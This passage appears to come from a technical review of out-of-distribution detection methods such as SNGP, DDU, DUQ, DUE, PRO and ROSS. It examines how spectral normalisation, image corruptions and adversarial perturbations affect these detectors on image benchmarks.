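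Their main target, the posterior excess risk, is the variance of the plausible functions at an input plus the squared distance between the functions' mean and the model's prediction. For example, if the plausible functions have a mean of 5 and a variance of 4, and the model predicts 8, the target is 4 + 9 = 13. They then compute the rank correlation between the model's uncertainty and the target, which is 1 if both put the inputs in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

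An SNGP model adapted to this task had a correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for a model that also puts a Gaussian process on a network's features but has no spectral normalisation. The two models also have different output layers, so the researchers ran a controlled comparison. They tuned three versions of each of eight neural-network methods: a standard network, one with spectral normalisation, and one with strong weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every training step. If spectral normalisation helped only through ordinary regularisation, weight decay should help about as much.

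Averaged over the methods, spectral normalisation raised a measure of how well the networks preserve local distances by 0.21, and weight decay raised it by 0.01. For the four methods that compute uncertainty from a single network's features, spectral normalisation improved the correlation with the excess risk by 0.10 to 0.11, and weight decay improved it by at most half as much. Regularisation may thus explain part of the benefit for these methods, but no more than half.

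For two of the four methods, both based on the Laplace approximation, Wizgall and colleagues attribute the gain to better distance preservation. The gain grew with depth, and the deeper standard networks preserved distances worst. Spectral normalisation did not change the quality of the estimates from ensembles and dropout, which derive uncertainty from disagreement between models. This agrees with the theory, because preserving distances between features helps less when the score does not measure them.

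These networks suit the theory better than image classifiers do. They have at most four residual blocks and no batch normalisation, and the first layer maps between 4 and 21 inputs to at least 32 features, so the network does not have to discard information.

### Why the results differ

Batch normalisation could explain much of the difference between the tabular networks and the image classifiers. Suppose a channel has the values 2, 4 and 6 for three images. Halving the layer's weights changes these to 1, 2 and 3, but batch normalisation standardises each channel, so it converts both sets to −1.22, 0 and 1.22. So when batch normalisation directly follows a convolution, scaling down the weights to satisfy a cap has almost no effect on the normalised output, however tight the cap is.

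In a standard ResNet-18, batch normalisation follows every convolution, so the constraint barely restricts the features that the network can compute, though it may still affect the speed of learning in some implementations. This would explain why the values in most rows of the ResNet-18 table vary so little, and it makes it less likely that the constraint itself caused SNGP's jump at c = 3. A standard ResNet-101 also has batch normalisation after every convolution, which gives further reason to doubt that constraining seven layers did harm by limiting what they could represent.

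In the Wide ResNet, however, the second convolution in each block feeds directly into the sum with the block's input, so reducing its weights does shrink g(x) relative to x. This may be why DDU's ablation found gains for the Wide ResNet but none for VGG-16, since CIFAR versions of VGG-16 usually have batch normalisation after every convolution. None of these studies tested this explanation by removing batch normalisation from an image classifier and repeating the comparison.

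How well SNGP detects OOD data also depends on the kind of data. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on white wines and tested whether their uncertainty could identify red ones. Most red wines have very different measurements from white wines, and distance to the training data alone separated them with an AUROC of 98.2%. SNGP reached 97.6%, and the similar model without spectral normalisation reached 86.7%. They then selected red and white wines that were equally far from the training data. SNGP's AUROC fell to 54.7%, and an ensemble of ten networks did best with 66.6%. A classifier trained to tell the two kinds of wine apart still reached 95.4%, so the measurements contained plenty of information that distance did not capture.

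Preserving distances should therefore help most when OOD inputs are far from the training data. For photographs, pixel distance is a poor guide to whether an image is OOD, so even a network that preserved it well might not detect near-OOD images.

Changes in the score or its implementation can affect detection more than spectral normalisation does. Steger and colleagues also trained Wide ResNets with spectral normalisation on CIFAR-100 and applied the density score, using DDU's published code. Over ten runs, the density score averaged an AUROC of 54.1% on Tiny ImageNet and 70.7% on SVHN, while softmax entropy on the same networks averaged 82.8% and 84.0%. Mukhoti and colleagues had reported 83.1% and 87.5% for the density score.

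The 29-point gap on Tiny ImageNet is almost six times the largest gain from the constraint in DDU's ablation, and the two groups' networks classified CIFAR-100 about equally well. Spectral normalisation did not prevent this failure. The density may be fragile on CIFAR-100, which has few training images per class.

### Other ways to avoid feature collapse

A poor density score does not prove that the features have collapsed. Steger and colleagues trained LeNet on Dirty-MNIST, and the density distinguished the ambiguous digits from pictures of clothing with an AUROC of only 79.8%. They then kept the network fixed and trained ten linear heads to agree on digits and disagree on clothing, which raised the AUROC to 98.1% on new clothing images. Linear heads can use only what is already in the features, so the features must have retained differences between the digits and clothing that the density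 did not capture.

Training on the same kind of OOD data as the test set is a good way to look for collapse, but it is unrealistic for building a detector. The method also worked, though less well, with other images. Training the heads to disagree on handwritten letters gave an AUROC of 93.5% on clothing, compared with 89.0% for ordinary heads. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 without spectral normalisation, training the heads to disagree on CIFAR-100 images raised AUROC from 93.6% to 96.3% on SVHN and from 89.0% to 91.4% on Tiny ImageNet. Apart from the doubtful SNGP result, these gains are larger than any that spectral normalisation produced in the same experiment.

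The choice of images is critical, however. One option, which needs no outside data, is to cut training photographs into patches and shuffle them. With a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, one version of this reduced AUROC on SVHN from 92.6% to 77.9%. Heads trained to disagree on the unaltered training images did worse than guessing on Tiny ImageNet, with an AUROC of 44.8%.

Data augmentation may also protect against collapse. A network that only has to tell 0 from 1 can succeed by looking for a straight line, and may then confuse a 7 with a 1. Steger and colleagues argue that training it on composite images, such as the top of a 0 joined to the bottom of a 1, would force it to learn more detailed features. AugMix helped in the SNGP experiments, which is consistent with this argument but does not show that it helped by preventing collapse.

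Detection sometimes fails because of the length of the feature vectors. Nguyen and colleagues expected the features of unfamiliar images to vary more between dropout passes. When they measured this variation by Euclidean distance after ten epochs of training, the features of NotMNIST letters varied less than those of MNIST digits. OOD images tended to have shorter feature vectors, and the Euclidean distance between two vectors shrinks when both become shorter. Spectral normalisation made the measurements more consistent over long training but did not correct their order. Measuring the angle between the vectors corrected the order without any constraint on the weights.

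*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* applies the same idea to its label-free score, dividing it by the length of the feature vector. Suppose ID features lie mainly along the first of two coordinates and the score is the size of the second. An ID image with features (20, 1) then scores 1 and an OOD image with features (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.5, although the OOD image should score higher. Dividing by length corrects the order by changing the scores to 0.05 and 0.71.

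On a ResNet-18 without spectral normalisation, this raised the average AUROC from 60.5% to 77.8% on near-OOD data and from 67.7% to 87.2% on far-OOD data. Near-OOD detection improved by 16 to 18 points on all four networks tested. But for one small Wide ResNet, the length had been the useful signal on SVHN, and removing it reduced AUROC from 79.4% to 30.0%.

A detector can also use earlier layers, where collapse may not yet have happened. Postels and colleagues recommended this in 2020, and Nguyen and colleagues measured the variation between dropout passes at every layer. In a test on text, they trained a network without spectral normalisation to recognise six European languages and used languages such as Basque and Tongan as OOD data. Adding the measurements from all layers to the softmax scores raised AUROC by 6 points on average and by up to 15. Their method needs many passes per input,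 whereas SNGP and DDU need only one.

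## Corrupted images, and perturbations added by the detector itself

The comparisons in the previous section used clean inputs, but a deployed detector will also receive blurred, noisy and badly compressed photographs. Researchers have tested SNGP (spectral normalisation with a Gaussian-process output) and DDU (spectral normalisation with a density fitted to the features) on such images. The results depend heavily on the detection score, and none isolates the effect of spectral normalisation. Some other detectors add small perturbations to the input themselves, because the scores of OOD images often change more than those of ID images. Spectral normalisation might reduce this difference by making the network smoother.

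### Flagging a blurred image, or classifying it well

A slightly blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog. One might want a detector to flag it because the training set contained no blurred images, or want the classifier to label it "dog" with a confidence that matches its accuracy on such images. A score that is good for one purpose can be poor for the other, as these invented figures show.

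| Image | Classifier's label | Uncertainty, detector A | Uncertainty, detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean dog | right | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Clean truck | right | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Blurred dog | right | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Blurred cat | wrong | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Detector A separates blurred images from clean ones with an AUROC of 100%, compared with 75% for detector B. When separating wrong labels from right ones, B scores 100% and A scores 67%. Both tasks use corrupted images and are scored by AUROC, so it is easy to mistake a result on one for a result on the other.

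### DDU and SNGP on corrupted CIFAR images

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* covers the first task by treating CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of the CIFAR-10 test set, as the OOD data for CIFAR-10 models and plotting AUROC against corruption intensity. The plots compare DDU's density with SNGP, softmax entropy and a deep ensemble on four architectures (Wide ResNet-28-10, ResNet-50, ResNet-110 and DenseNet-121). According to the paper, DDU beat the other single-network methods on all four and often matched the ensemble. The plots don't include the density without spectral normalisation, so DDU's lead may come mostly from the density, which also accounted for much of its gain on clean images.

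For the second task, SNGP's developers measured accuracy and calibration on corrupted images. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) ran a broader test in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*. They trained six single-network methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and applied 15 corruptions at five strengths. Only SNGP and DDU used spectral normalisation, while DUQ uses a gradient penalty. The other three try to keep information in the features without preserving distances: MIR trains the network so that a second network can reconstruct the image from its features, DCU first trains the network to tell individual images apart, and PostNet fits a flexible density to the features during training.

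The AUROCs below measure how well each method's uncertainty separates wrong predictions from right ones, and are averages over five runs.

| Method | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 (%) | AUROC, corrupted CIFAR-10 (%) | AUROC, corrupted CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 88.2 | 78.2 | 76.2 |
| Dropout | 88.5 | 86.6 | 81.8 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.0 | 85.0 | 82.4 |
| SNGP | 90.3 | 83.3 | 78.8 |
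| DDU | 88.4 | 67.3 | 63.5 |
| DUQ | 86.0 | 77.3 | did not train |
| MIR | 88.9 | 79.0 | 72.6 |
| DCU | 94.5 | 79.4 | 75.0 |
| PostNet | 88.2 | 78.4 | 74.3 |

SNGP was the best of the single-network methods and DDU the worst. Both use spectral normalisation, so the difference must come largely from the rest of the method, most likely the detection score. Postels and colleagues note that SNGP derives its uncertainty from its class predictions, whereas a density depends only on where an image's features lie. A blurred image of a cat can therefore have features close to those of the training images and still get an unreliable label, like the half-hidden dog in the earlier example. DDU is designed to catch such images with softmax entropy, so the experiment tests the density on a task for which it isn't intended.

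This version of DDU may also not have worked properly. On clean images, its density had an AUROC of 66.3% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 63.8% against CIFAR-100, compared with 94.8% and 90.0% for the ResNet-50 in DDU's own paper. That ResNet-50 was also a much better classifier, with an accuracy of 94.9%. The main text of the 2022 study describes its CIFAR networks as ResNet-50s, but the training details in the appendix are for a ResNet-18 with 100 features. Steger and colleagues later had similar trouble with the density on CIFAR-100, so the density may simply be hard to reproduce.

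Postels and colleagues concluded that single-network methods detect OOD data well but are poorly calibrated under corruption. Their own results only partly support this for the two methods with spectral normalisation. The table shows AUROCs for OOD detection on clean images.

| AUROC (%) | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
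| Dropout | 88.5 | 82.0 | 84.6 | 73.5 |
| Deep ensemble | 93.7 | 75.8 | 74.1 | 75.6 |
| SNGP | 92.5 | 86.1 | 79.5 | 68.6 |
| DDU | 66.3 | 63.8 | 80.9 | 76.4 |
| DCU | 99.2 | 92.1 | 97.8 | 75.5 |

SNGP and DDU each beat both dropout and the ensemble on only one of the four tests. DCU, which does not constrain its weights, was the strongest detector, although longer training and heavier data augmentation also gave it an advantage. So SNGP was the exception to the second half of the conclusion, and DDU was mostly the exception to the first.

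### Corrupted driving scenes

The same study extended SNGP, DDU and MIR to semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image, for example as road or pedestrian. One test applied the 15 corruptions to Cityscapes, a dataset of street photographs. The other used scenes from the driving simulator CARLA. There, the networks trained on midday scenes and were tested on scenes ranging from midday until the sun was five degrees below the horizon, and on scenes in increasingly heavy rain.

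| AUROC for wrong against right pixels (%) | Corrupted Cityscapes | CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 81.5 | 85.4 |
| Dropout | 84.6 | 84.3 |
| Deep ensemble | 83.5 | 86.3 |
| SNGP | 83.3 | 85.3 |
| DDU | 73.1 | 46.7 |
| MIR | 72.9 | 74.4 |

On CARLA, DDU's density was worse than guessing at identifying mislabelled pixels. SNGP scored 0.1 points below softmax entropy there on one measure of calibration and slightly below it on the other, although Postels and colleagues write that SNGP consistently did better. SNGP's advantage on artificial corruptions therefore did not carry over to CARLA's more realistic change in lighting.

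### Varying the strength of the constraint

If these methods work because they preserve distances, their results should depend on how strongly training enforces distance preservation. To check this, Postels and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST with many regularisation strengths and tested them on digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. For each method, they computed the correlation between regularisation strength and how well uncertainty ranked predictions by correctness.

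The correlation was 0.76 for MIR, 0.58 for SNGP, −0.30 for DDU and −0.83 for DUQ. The signs for SNGP and DDU are hard to interpret, because a smaller coefficient c means a stronger constraint and it is unclear from the paper whether the calculation reversed the sign to account for this. Under either convention, tightening the constraint tended to help one of these two methods and hurt the other, because their correlations have opposite signs.

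The −0.83 for DUQ concerns the gradient penalty, not spectral normalisation, and suggests that a stronger penalty made the ranking worse. When the researchers chose the penalty's weight by validation loss, the best value was zero on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST. DUQ's results on corrupted CIFAR-10 therefore seem to come from networks trained without the penalty.

The researchers also measured OOD detection on these networks, using pictures of clothing and handwritten characters from other alphabets as OOD data. AUROC depended on regularisation strength for MIR and dropout but not for the methods that constrain distances. They argue that Euclidean distance between images means little, so preserving it more faithfully does not help.

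That may be right, but the experiment is a weak test of spectral normalisation. The network had three hidden layers of 100 units, and the paper mentions no residual connections, although it states that spectral normalisation requires them. The search for the best coefficient, which caps the spectral norm of the weights, covered values from 1 to 15. If the weights never reached most of those caps, changing the cap would make no difference, even if preserving distances helps detection.

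### Noise on both ID and OOD images

Detectors also have to tell unfamiliar images from familiar ones when both are noisy. *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a method called FSSD. The method is based on the observation that all images have similar features in a newly initialised network. Training moves the features of the training images away from this starting point, and moves those of other images further the more they resemble the training images. The features of an unfamiliar image, such as a house number, should therefore stay close to where they began.

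FSSD locates the starting point by feeding images of random noise to the trained network and averaging their features. The score is the distance between a new image's features and this average, and a short distance suggests an OOD image. The full method also perturbs each image slightly to increase the distance, and combines scores from several layers. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, its AUROC was 99.5%, compared with 89.9% for softmax confidence and 93.7% for an ensemble. However, it used 1,000 images from each dataset to tune the perturbation and weight the layers, whereas SNGP and DDU need no OOD images.

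Huang and colleagues then added two kinds of noise to both the ID and the OOD test images, without retuning the method. They report that FSSD remained reliable, while other methods could perform worse. They did not include a network with spectral normalisation.

The success of FSSD is hard to reconcile with the theory behind spectral normalisation. The FSSD paper says that others add a Lipschitz constraint to improve detection, whereas FSSD exploits the fact that trained networks are not Lipschitz. An ordinary ReLU network with finite weights always has a finite Lipschitz constant, so the claim has to mean that the constant is very large. More importantly, FSSD works because an image of a house number and an image of pure noise have similar features despite being far apart in pixel space. A network that preserved distances would keep their features apart. If the pixel distance were 20 and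 the network kept at least 0.28 of every distance, as in the tightest case worked out earlier, their features would be at least 5.6 apart. Features can evidently collapse without harming detection, provided that OOD images collapse onto each other and not onto ID images.

### PRO: lowering the score on purpose

Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025) observed in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a small perturbation can lower a network's confidence more on OOD images than on ID images. Their method, perturbation-rectified OOD detection (PRO), starts with a score that is higher for more ID-like images. It changes every pixel value slightly in the direction that lowers the score, repeats this several times, and uses the lowest score it finds. Suppose an ID image has a confidence of 0.95 and an OOD image 0.96. The detector then ranks them wrongly, but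 if PRO lowers these values to 0.93 and 0.80, the ranking becomes correct.

ODIN, an older method, perturbs images in the opposite direction to raise the network's confidence, on the theory that it rises more for ID images. The table shows clean AUROCs for CIFAR-10 models, averaged over six OOD datasets. Generalised entropy is a variant of softmax entropy. Others had trained the second network to be robust to corruption.

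| AUROC (%) | Ordinary ResNet-18 | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 89.8 | 91.6 |
| Softmax confidence with PRO | 90.1 | 91.6 |
| Generalised entropy | 90.3 | 92.1 |
| Generalised entropy with PRO | 91.8 | 95.0 |
| ODIN | 86.3 | 78.8 |

PRO's gain depended on the score and the network. With generalised entropy, it was 1.5 points on the ordinary network and 2.9 on the robust one, while softmax confidence hardly improved on either. The share of OOD images accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ID images fell more. With softmax confidence on the ordinary network, it fell from 37.2% to 31.4%.

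The benefit shrank as the number of classes grew. With CIFAR-100 and an ordinary network, PRO improved generalised entropy by about 0.1 points, and on ImageNet it helped mainly with near-OOD images. Chen and colleagues found that the same perturbation moves the scores of ID images more when a model has more classes, so it does less to separate them from OOD images.

They also argue that adversarial training should help PRO. If the average cross-entropy loss on attacked ID images is below E, the average confidence on those images is above e^(−E). For example, a loss below 0.1 guarantees an average confidence above about 90.5%. No such limit applies to OOD images, which training never includes, so their confidence can still fall sharply. The robust network in the table is imperfect evidence for this argument, because the researchers selected their robust models mainly for resistance to general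 corruptions, not to attacks.

### ROSS: measuring how much the score moves

In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) argue that PRO and ODIN each defend against attacks in one direction but remain vulnerable in the other. They report, for instance, that one version of PRO degrades severely when an attacker raises the scores of OOD images. Their method, ROSS, adds random noise instead of searching in a chosen direction.

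ROSS makes 25 noisy copies of an image and computes an existing score, such as generalised entropy, for each. It takes the median M of these scores and their median absolute deviation D, which is the median distance between a score and M. A few extreme scores have little effect on either. The final score is

min(T, M) + max(0, M − T) × (1 + λ/D),

where T is a threshold that 95% of ID validation images exceed, and λ sets the size of the bonus for stability. Take T = 0.5 and λ = 0.05. An image with M = 0.9 and D = 0.05 scores 1.3, and one with the same median but D = 0.2 scores 1.0. An image with M = 0.3 scores 0.3 however stable it is. The threshold is there because some far-OOD images have scores that are low but very stable, and a bonus would make them look familiar.

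The supplement to *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* shows how the noise level affects clean and attacked AUROC for a CIFAR-10 model scored by generalised entropy. The AUROCs are averaged over the OOD datasets. The attacks use PGD either to lower the scores of ID images or to raise those of OOD images.

| Noise level | Clean (%) | ID attacked, 4/255 (%) | OOD attacked, 4/255 (%) | ID attacked, 8/255 (%) | OOD attacked, 8/255 (%) |
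|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2 | 66.0 | 55.7 | 44.8 | 18.9 |
| 0.05 | 89.6 | 71.1 | 66.7 | 54.9 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 84.7 | 72.0 | 71.6 | 56.9 | 54.3 |
| 0.25 | 58.8 | 57.4 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 50.5 |

At the recommended noise level of 0.1, ROSS is about equally robust in both directions, but its AUROC on clean images is considerably lower, at 84.7% against the 90.3% that Chen and colleagues report for plain generalised entropy on the same six OOD datasets. Under the stronger attacks it does only slightly better than guessing. At the highest noise level, 0.25, ROSS loses the least AUROC under attack, but it hardly works even on clean images.

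The attacks may also be too weak, because they follow the gradient of the underlying score and not of ROSS itself. The researchers also tried attacking ROSS directly, averaging over its random noise with five noisy copies and a budget of 4/255. This attack was less effective, leaving AUROC about 3 points higher. A better attack could still lower the figures, since no proof guarantees them.

Instability is also an unreliable signal. On CIFAR-10, D alone separated ID from OOD images with an AUROC of 70.5% when the score was generalised entropy and 82.3% when it was softmax confidence. With generalised entropy, the AUROC was only 34.4% on CIFAR-100 and 38.4% on ImageNet. Both are well below 50%, so ID images tended to have less stable scores than OOD images, contrary to the method's assumption. The stability bonus therefore made almost no difference on these two datasets. On CIFAR-100, for example,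 ROSS had a clean AUROC of 69.8%, the same as the median score alone.

### Would spectral normalisation remove the signal?

PRO and ROSS both need the score to be steeper around OOD images than around ID images. For ROSS, if the score is roughly linear near an image, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives D = 0.067 times the score's steepness there. For example, a steepness of 0.5 around an ID image and 2 around an OOD image would give D values of 0.034 and 0.135. A Lipschitz constraint would limit D, because a score with Lipschitz constant L can never have a D above 0.067 × L at this noise level.

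A constraint that halved the steepness everywhere would do little harm. The OOD image's score would still be four times as steep as the ID image's, and doubling the noise would restore the original values. Capping the steepness at 0.5 would be much worse, because it would leave the ID image's steepness unchanged and reduce the OOD image's to the same value, removing the difference between them. Spectral normalisation limits the weights, so it affects all inputs, whereas adversarial training directly smooths the network only around the training images. This may be why a robust network can help PRO even if a tight Lipschitz constraint would not.

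The effect could be negligible at the usual settings, because a cap of c = 6 on every layer allows the score to be extremely steep and batch normalisation can undo much of the constraint. The conflict should matter most for networks with tight caps, where the theoretical guarantees are also strongest. Losing the signal would have some benefit, since an attacker relies on the same steepness to make an OOD image look familiar.

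The experiments on PRO, ROSS and FSSD described here do not show how spectral normalisation affects these detectors, because none compares networks with and without it. Among the corruption experiments, DDU's plots and the tests by Postels and colleagues corrupt only ID images, while FSSD's noise test also corrupts OOD images but does not vary the constraint. One could fill both gaps by training the same network with several values of c, adding the same noise or blur to ID and OOD images, and recording the AUROC and how much each group's scores change. If a tighter cap reduced the changes in both groups' scores by the same proportion, perturbation-based detectors could compensate with larger perturbations. If it mainly reduced the change in OOD scores, spectral normalisation would be removing the information these detectors use.

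## A 2022 attack on SNGP, DUE, DUQ and deep ensembles

The perturbations in the previous section were either accidental or added by the detector itself. An attacker who can alter an OOD image will instead look for the change that makes it look most in-distribution to the detector. Zeng and colleagues tested such attacks on SNGP and DUE, which use spectral normalisation, and on DUQ and deep ensembles, which do not.

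SNGP's rejection rate on images of house numbers fell from 90% to 2%, so a detector with spectral normalisation can fail almost completely under a small perturbation. The experiment does not show whether spectral normalisation made SNGP more or less vulnerable, because it did not include an attack on SNGP without it. The comparison with ensembles is also unfair, because the ensembles faced a much weaker attack.

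### DUQ: a penalty on gradients

DUQ is the oldest of the three single-network methods in the attack. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, replaced the softmax layer with distances. During training, DUQ keeps a running average of the features of each class, called the centroid. It then scores a new image for each class by

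exp(−m / 2σ²),

where m is the mean squared difference between the image's features and the centroid, and σ sets how quickly the score falls. With σ = 0.1, the value used for CIFAR-10, an image with m = 0.001 scores 0.95, one with m = 0.01 scores 0.61 and one with m = 0.05 scores 0.08. The scores for the ten classes do not have to add up to one, so DUQ can give a house number a low score for every class, which softmax cannot do.

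Nothing in this design stops the network from placing a house number on the "truck" centroid. To discourage such collapse, DUQ adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ (‖g‖² − 1)²,

where g is the gradient of the summed class scores with respect to the pixels. The penalty is zero when the squared length of g is 1, λ when it is 0 and 4λ when it is 3. It therefore punishes a network for responding too little to its input as well as too much. On the two-moons data, a version that punished only steep gradients left the network overconfident far from the training points.

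The paper tests DUQ with and without its penalty, a kind of comparison that is rare for spectral normalisation. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, the penalty raised DUQ's AUROC from 86.1% ± 3.2 to 92.7% ± 1.3, while accuracy fell from 94.2% to 93.2%. An ordinary softmax network scored 90.6% and an ensemble of five scored 93.3%, so DUQ beat a single standard network only with the penalty. The benefit was much smaller for a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, where AUROC was 94.8% without the penalty, 95.5% with a weak one and 93.2% with a stronger one.

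The penalty has weaker theoretical support than spectral normalisation. It controls the length of a single gradient. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,071 directions perpendicular to that gradient, and a tiny step along any of them leaves the summed scores unchanged. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge this and call their explanation speculative. The penalty also applies only at the training images, whereas spectral normalisation's cap on the weights holds for every input.

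*Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* reports that training DUQ with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet did not produce a reasonable model. It attributes the failure to the gradient penalty and uses spectral normalisation instead. With careful tuning, this version reached an AUROC of 88.7% on SVHN, close to DDU's 89.6%, but its spread was ±6.3 points against DDU's ±1.6.

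### DUE: a sparse Gaussian process

The group behind DUQ also moved to spectral normalisation. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation). Like SNGP, DUE places a Gaussian process on the features of a network with capped weights, but it approximates the Gaussian process differently.

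SNGP approximates a Gaussian process with random cosine functions. DUE instead uses a sparse approximation, learning a small set of inducing points, positions in feature space that stand in for the whole training set. It needs only ten for CIFAR-10, so it inverts a 10 by 10 matrix instead of a 50,000 by 50,000 one. The sparse approximation also avoids a flaw in SNGP. In a test on one-dimensional data, SNGP was suitably uncertain in a region with no training data after training on 1,000 points, but after training on a million it was as certain there as on the training data. DUE's uncertainty in that region stayed wide.

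van Amersfoort and colleagues argue that a Gaussian process trained together with a network actively encourages collapse. Its training objective includes the logarithm of the determinant of the kernel matrix, and training pushes this term down. For two images with similarity k, and ignoring noise, the determinant is 1 − k². If k is 0.5, the logarithm is −0.29, and if k is 0.99, it is −3.9. The network can therefore lower its loss by moving images together in feature space, whether or not they are alike.

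DUE counters this with residual connections and spectral normalisation at c = 3, the smallest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy. Unlike SNGP, it also limits how much the batch normalisation layers can stretch each channel, which makes its constraint harder for the network to undo. In ordinary Wide ResNets, the group found that these layers could stretch a channel by a factor of up to about 12, and that the factor was above 1 for 95% of channels.

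On clean inputs, DUE did slightly better than the other single models but not as well as an ensemble of five. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, its AUROC averaged 95.8% over five runs, compared with 94.0% for both SNGP and DUQ, 93.2% for a plain Wide ResNet and 96.7% for the ensemble. The paper also reports 87.6% for a version of DUE without spectral normalisation, but that version used VGG-19, which has no residual connections and was two points less accurate. The eight-point gap therefore doesn't isolate the effect of spectral normalisation.

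### How the models fared

The attacker in the study by Zeng and colleagues starts with an OOD image that the model would reject and looks for a small change that makes the model confident about it. The attack succeeds whichever class the model chooses, so a house number may be classified as a truck or a dog. The attacker leaves the ID images unchanged.

The attack budget was 0.016 for house numbers and 0.1 for NotMNIST letters. If these budgets limit the change to each pixel value, as is usual, they are about 4/255 and 25/255. The last column of the table shows how much of the clean rejection rate remained.

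| Model | OOD data | Budget | Rejected, clean | Rejected, attacked | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNGP | SVHN | 0.016 | 90% | 2% | 2% |
| DUE | SVHN | 0.016 | 95% | 81% | 85% |
| DUQ | SVHN | 0.016 | 100% | 72% | 72% |
| Deep ensemble | SVHN | 0.016 | 53% | 43% | 81% |
| SNGP | NotMNIST | 0.1 | 80% | 17% | 21% |
| DUE | NotMNIST | 0.1 | 69% | 1% | 1% |

SNGP rejected 37 percentage points more of the clean house numbers than the ensemble did, but 41 points fewer under attack. A second table in the paper gives the attacked ensemble's rejection rate as 39%, which would make the gap under attack 37 points.

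SNGP's 2% is strong evidence that it is vulnerable, because the attack found a successful perturbation for almost every house number and a better attack could only find more. The higher figures for DUE, DUQ and the ensemble are much weaker evidence that those methods are robust, since they show only that this attack failed.

Zeng and colleagues did not report SNGP's AUROC, and it cannot be inferred from the fall in the rejection rate, because that rate covers only OOD images. If the attacked house numbers still had lower confidence than the CIFAR-10 images, a higher threshold would restore detection.

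The clean figures are hard to compare for the same reason. In the 2022 SNGP paper, SNGP's AUROC on clean SVHN images was only about one point above the ensemble's, so most of the 37-point gap in rejection rates may be due to SNGP being less confident on all images, including those it was supposed to accept.

DUQ's perfect score on clean images is even more doubtful. An AUROC of 92.7%, as in the original DUQ experiment, means that 7.3% of the pairs are in the wrong order. A threshold that rejects every house number also rejects the CIFAR-10 image in each of those pairs, and therefore at least 7.3% of the CIFAR-10 test set. The true figure would probably be much higher, because the original DUQ's scores for house numbers were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, and rejecting them all would have required a threshold close to 1.

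### One step against ten

Zeng and colleagues attacked SNGP, DUE and DUQ with ten steps but the deep ensembles with only one. A one-step attack computes the gradient at the original image and uses the whole perturbation budget in that direction, while a ten-step attack can adjust its direction after each step.

The difference can be very large. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) compares FGSM, the standard one-step attack, with PGD, its iterated version, on detectors for already trained networks. These are its AUROCs for CIFAR-10 models.

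| Detector | One step (FGSM) | Many steps (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised entropy | 81.3% | 41.8% |
| SCALE | 77.5% | 34.5% |
| ASH | 70.6% | 31.2% |
| NNGuide | 53.0% | 30.3% |

SCALE and ASH adjust the network's internal activations before computing a score, and NNGuide compares an image's features with those of its nearest training images. Three of the four methods looked reasonably robust under the one-step FGSM attack, but all four did worse than guessing under the multi-step PGD attack. Testing an ensemble with only a one-step attack could be just as misleading.

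Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that their attack did not make full use of larger budgets. When they raised the budget, the ensemble's rejection rate went up. A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so an attack that made full use of it could never do worse. Suppose an ensemble's confidence on an image of a house number is 0.60, rises to 0.85 after a small shift in the gradient's direction and falls to 0.70 after a larger one. If the ensemble rejects inputs with confidence below 0.8, a one-step attack succeeds with the small budget but overshoots with the large one, even though the successful perturbation is still available. The ensemble's rejection rate at large budgets therefore reflects the attack's weakness more than the ensemble's robustness.

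The reversal between SNGP and the ensemble may therefore be partly or wholly an artefact of how the ensemble was attacked. SNGP's own collapse does not depend on the attack on the ensemble.

### Is spectral normalisation to blame?

Even with equal attacks, the comparison would not isolate the effect of spectral normalisation. An SNGP model differs from a plain ensemble in its output layer and number of networks as well as in the constraint on its weights, and any of these could change how easily an attacker can raise the model's confidence. For example, an attacker targeting an ensemble has to make several networks confident about the same class at once.

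A comparison of SNGP with DUE is more informative, because both use spectral normalisation. On house numbers, DUE kept 85% of its rejections and SNGP kept 2%. On NotMNIST the order was reversed, with DUE keeping 1% and SNGP 21%. Their shared use of spectral normalisation cannot explain these differences. Neither the type of Gaussian process nor DUE's tighter constraint, with its smaller recommended coefficient and its cap on batch normalisation, can by itself explain the reversal.

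The NotMNIST experiment is also a poor test of the theory. The MNIST classifier was LeNet-5, which has no residual connections, so the theorem does not apply to it. For the house numbers, a tight bound on how much the network stretches and shrinks distances would have kept an attacked image's features away from those of any training image, but the coefficients recommended for SNGP and DUE do not give such a bound.

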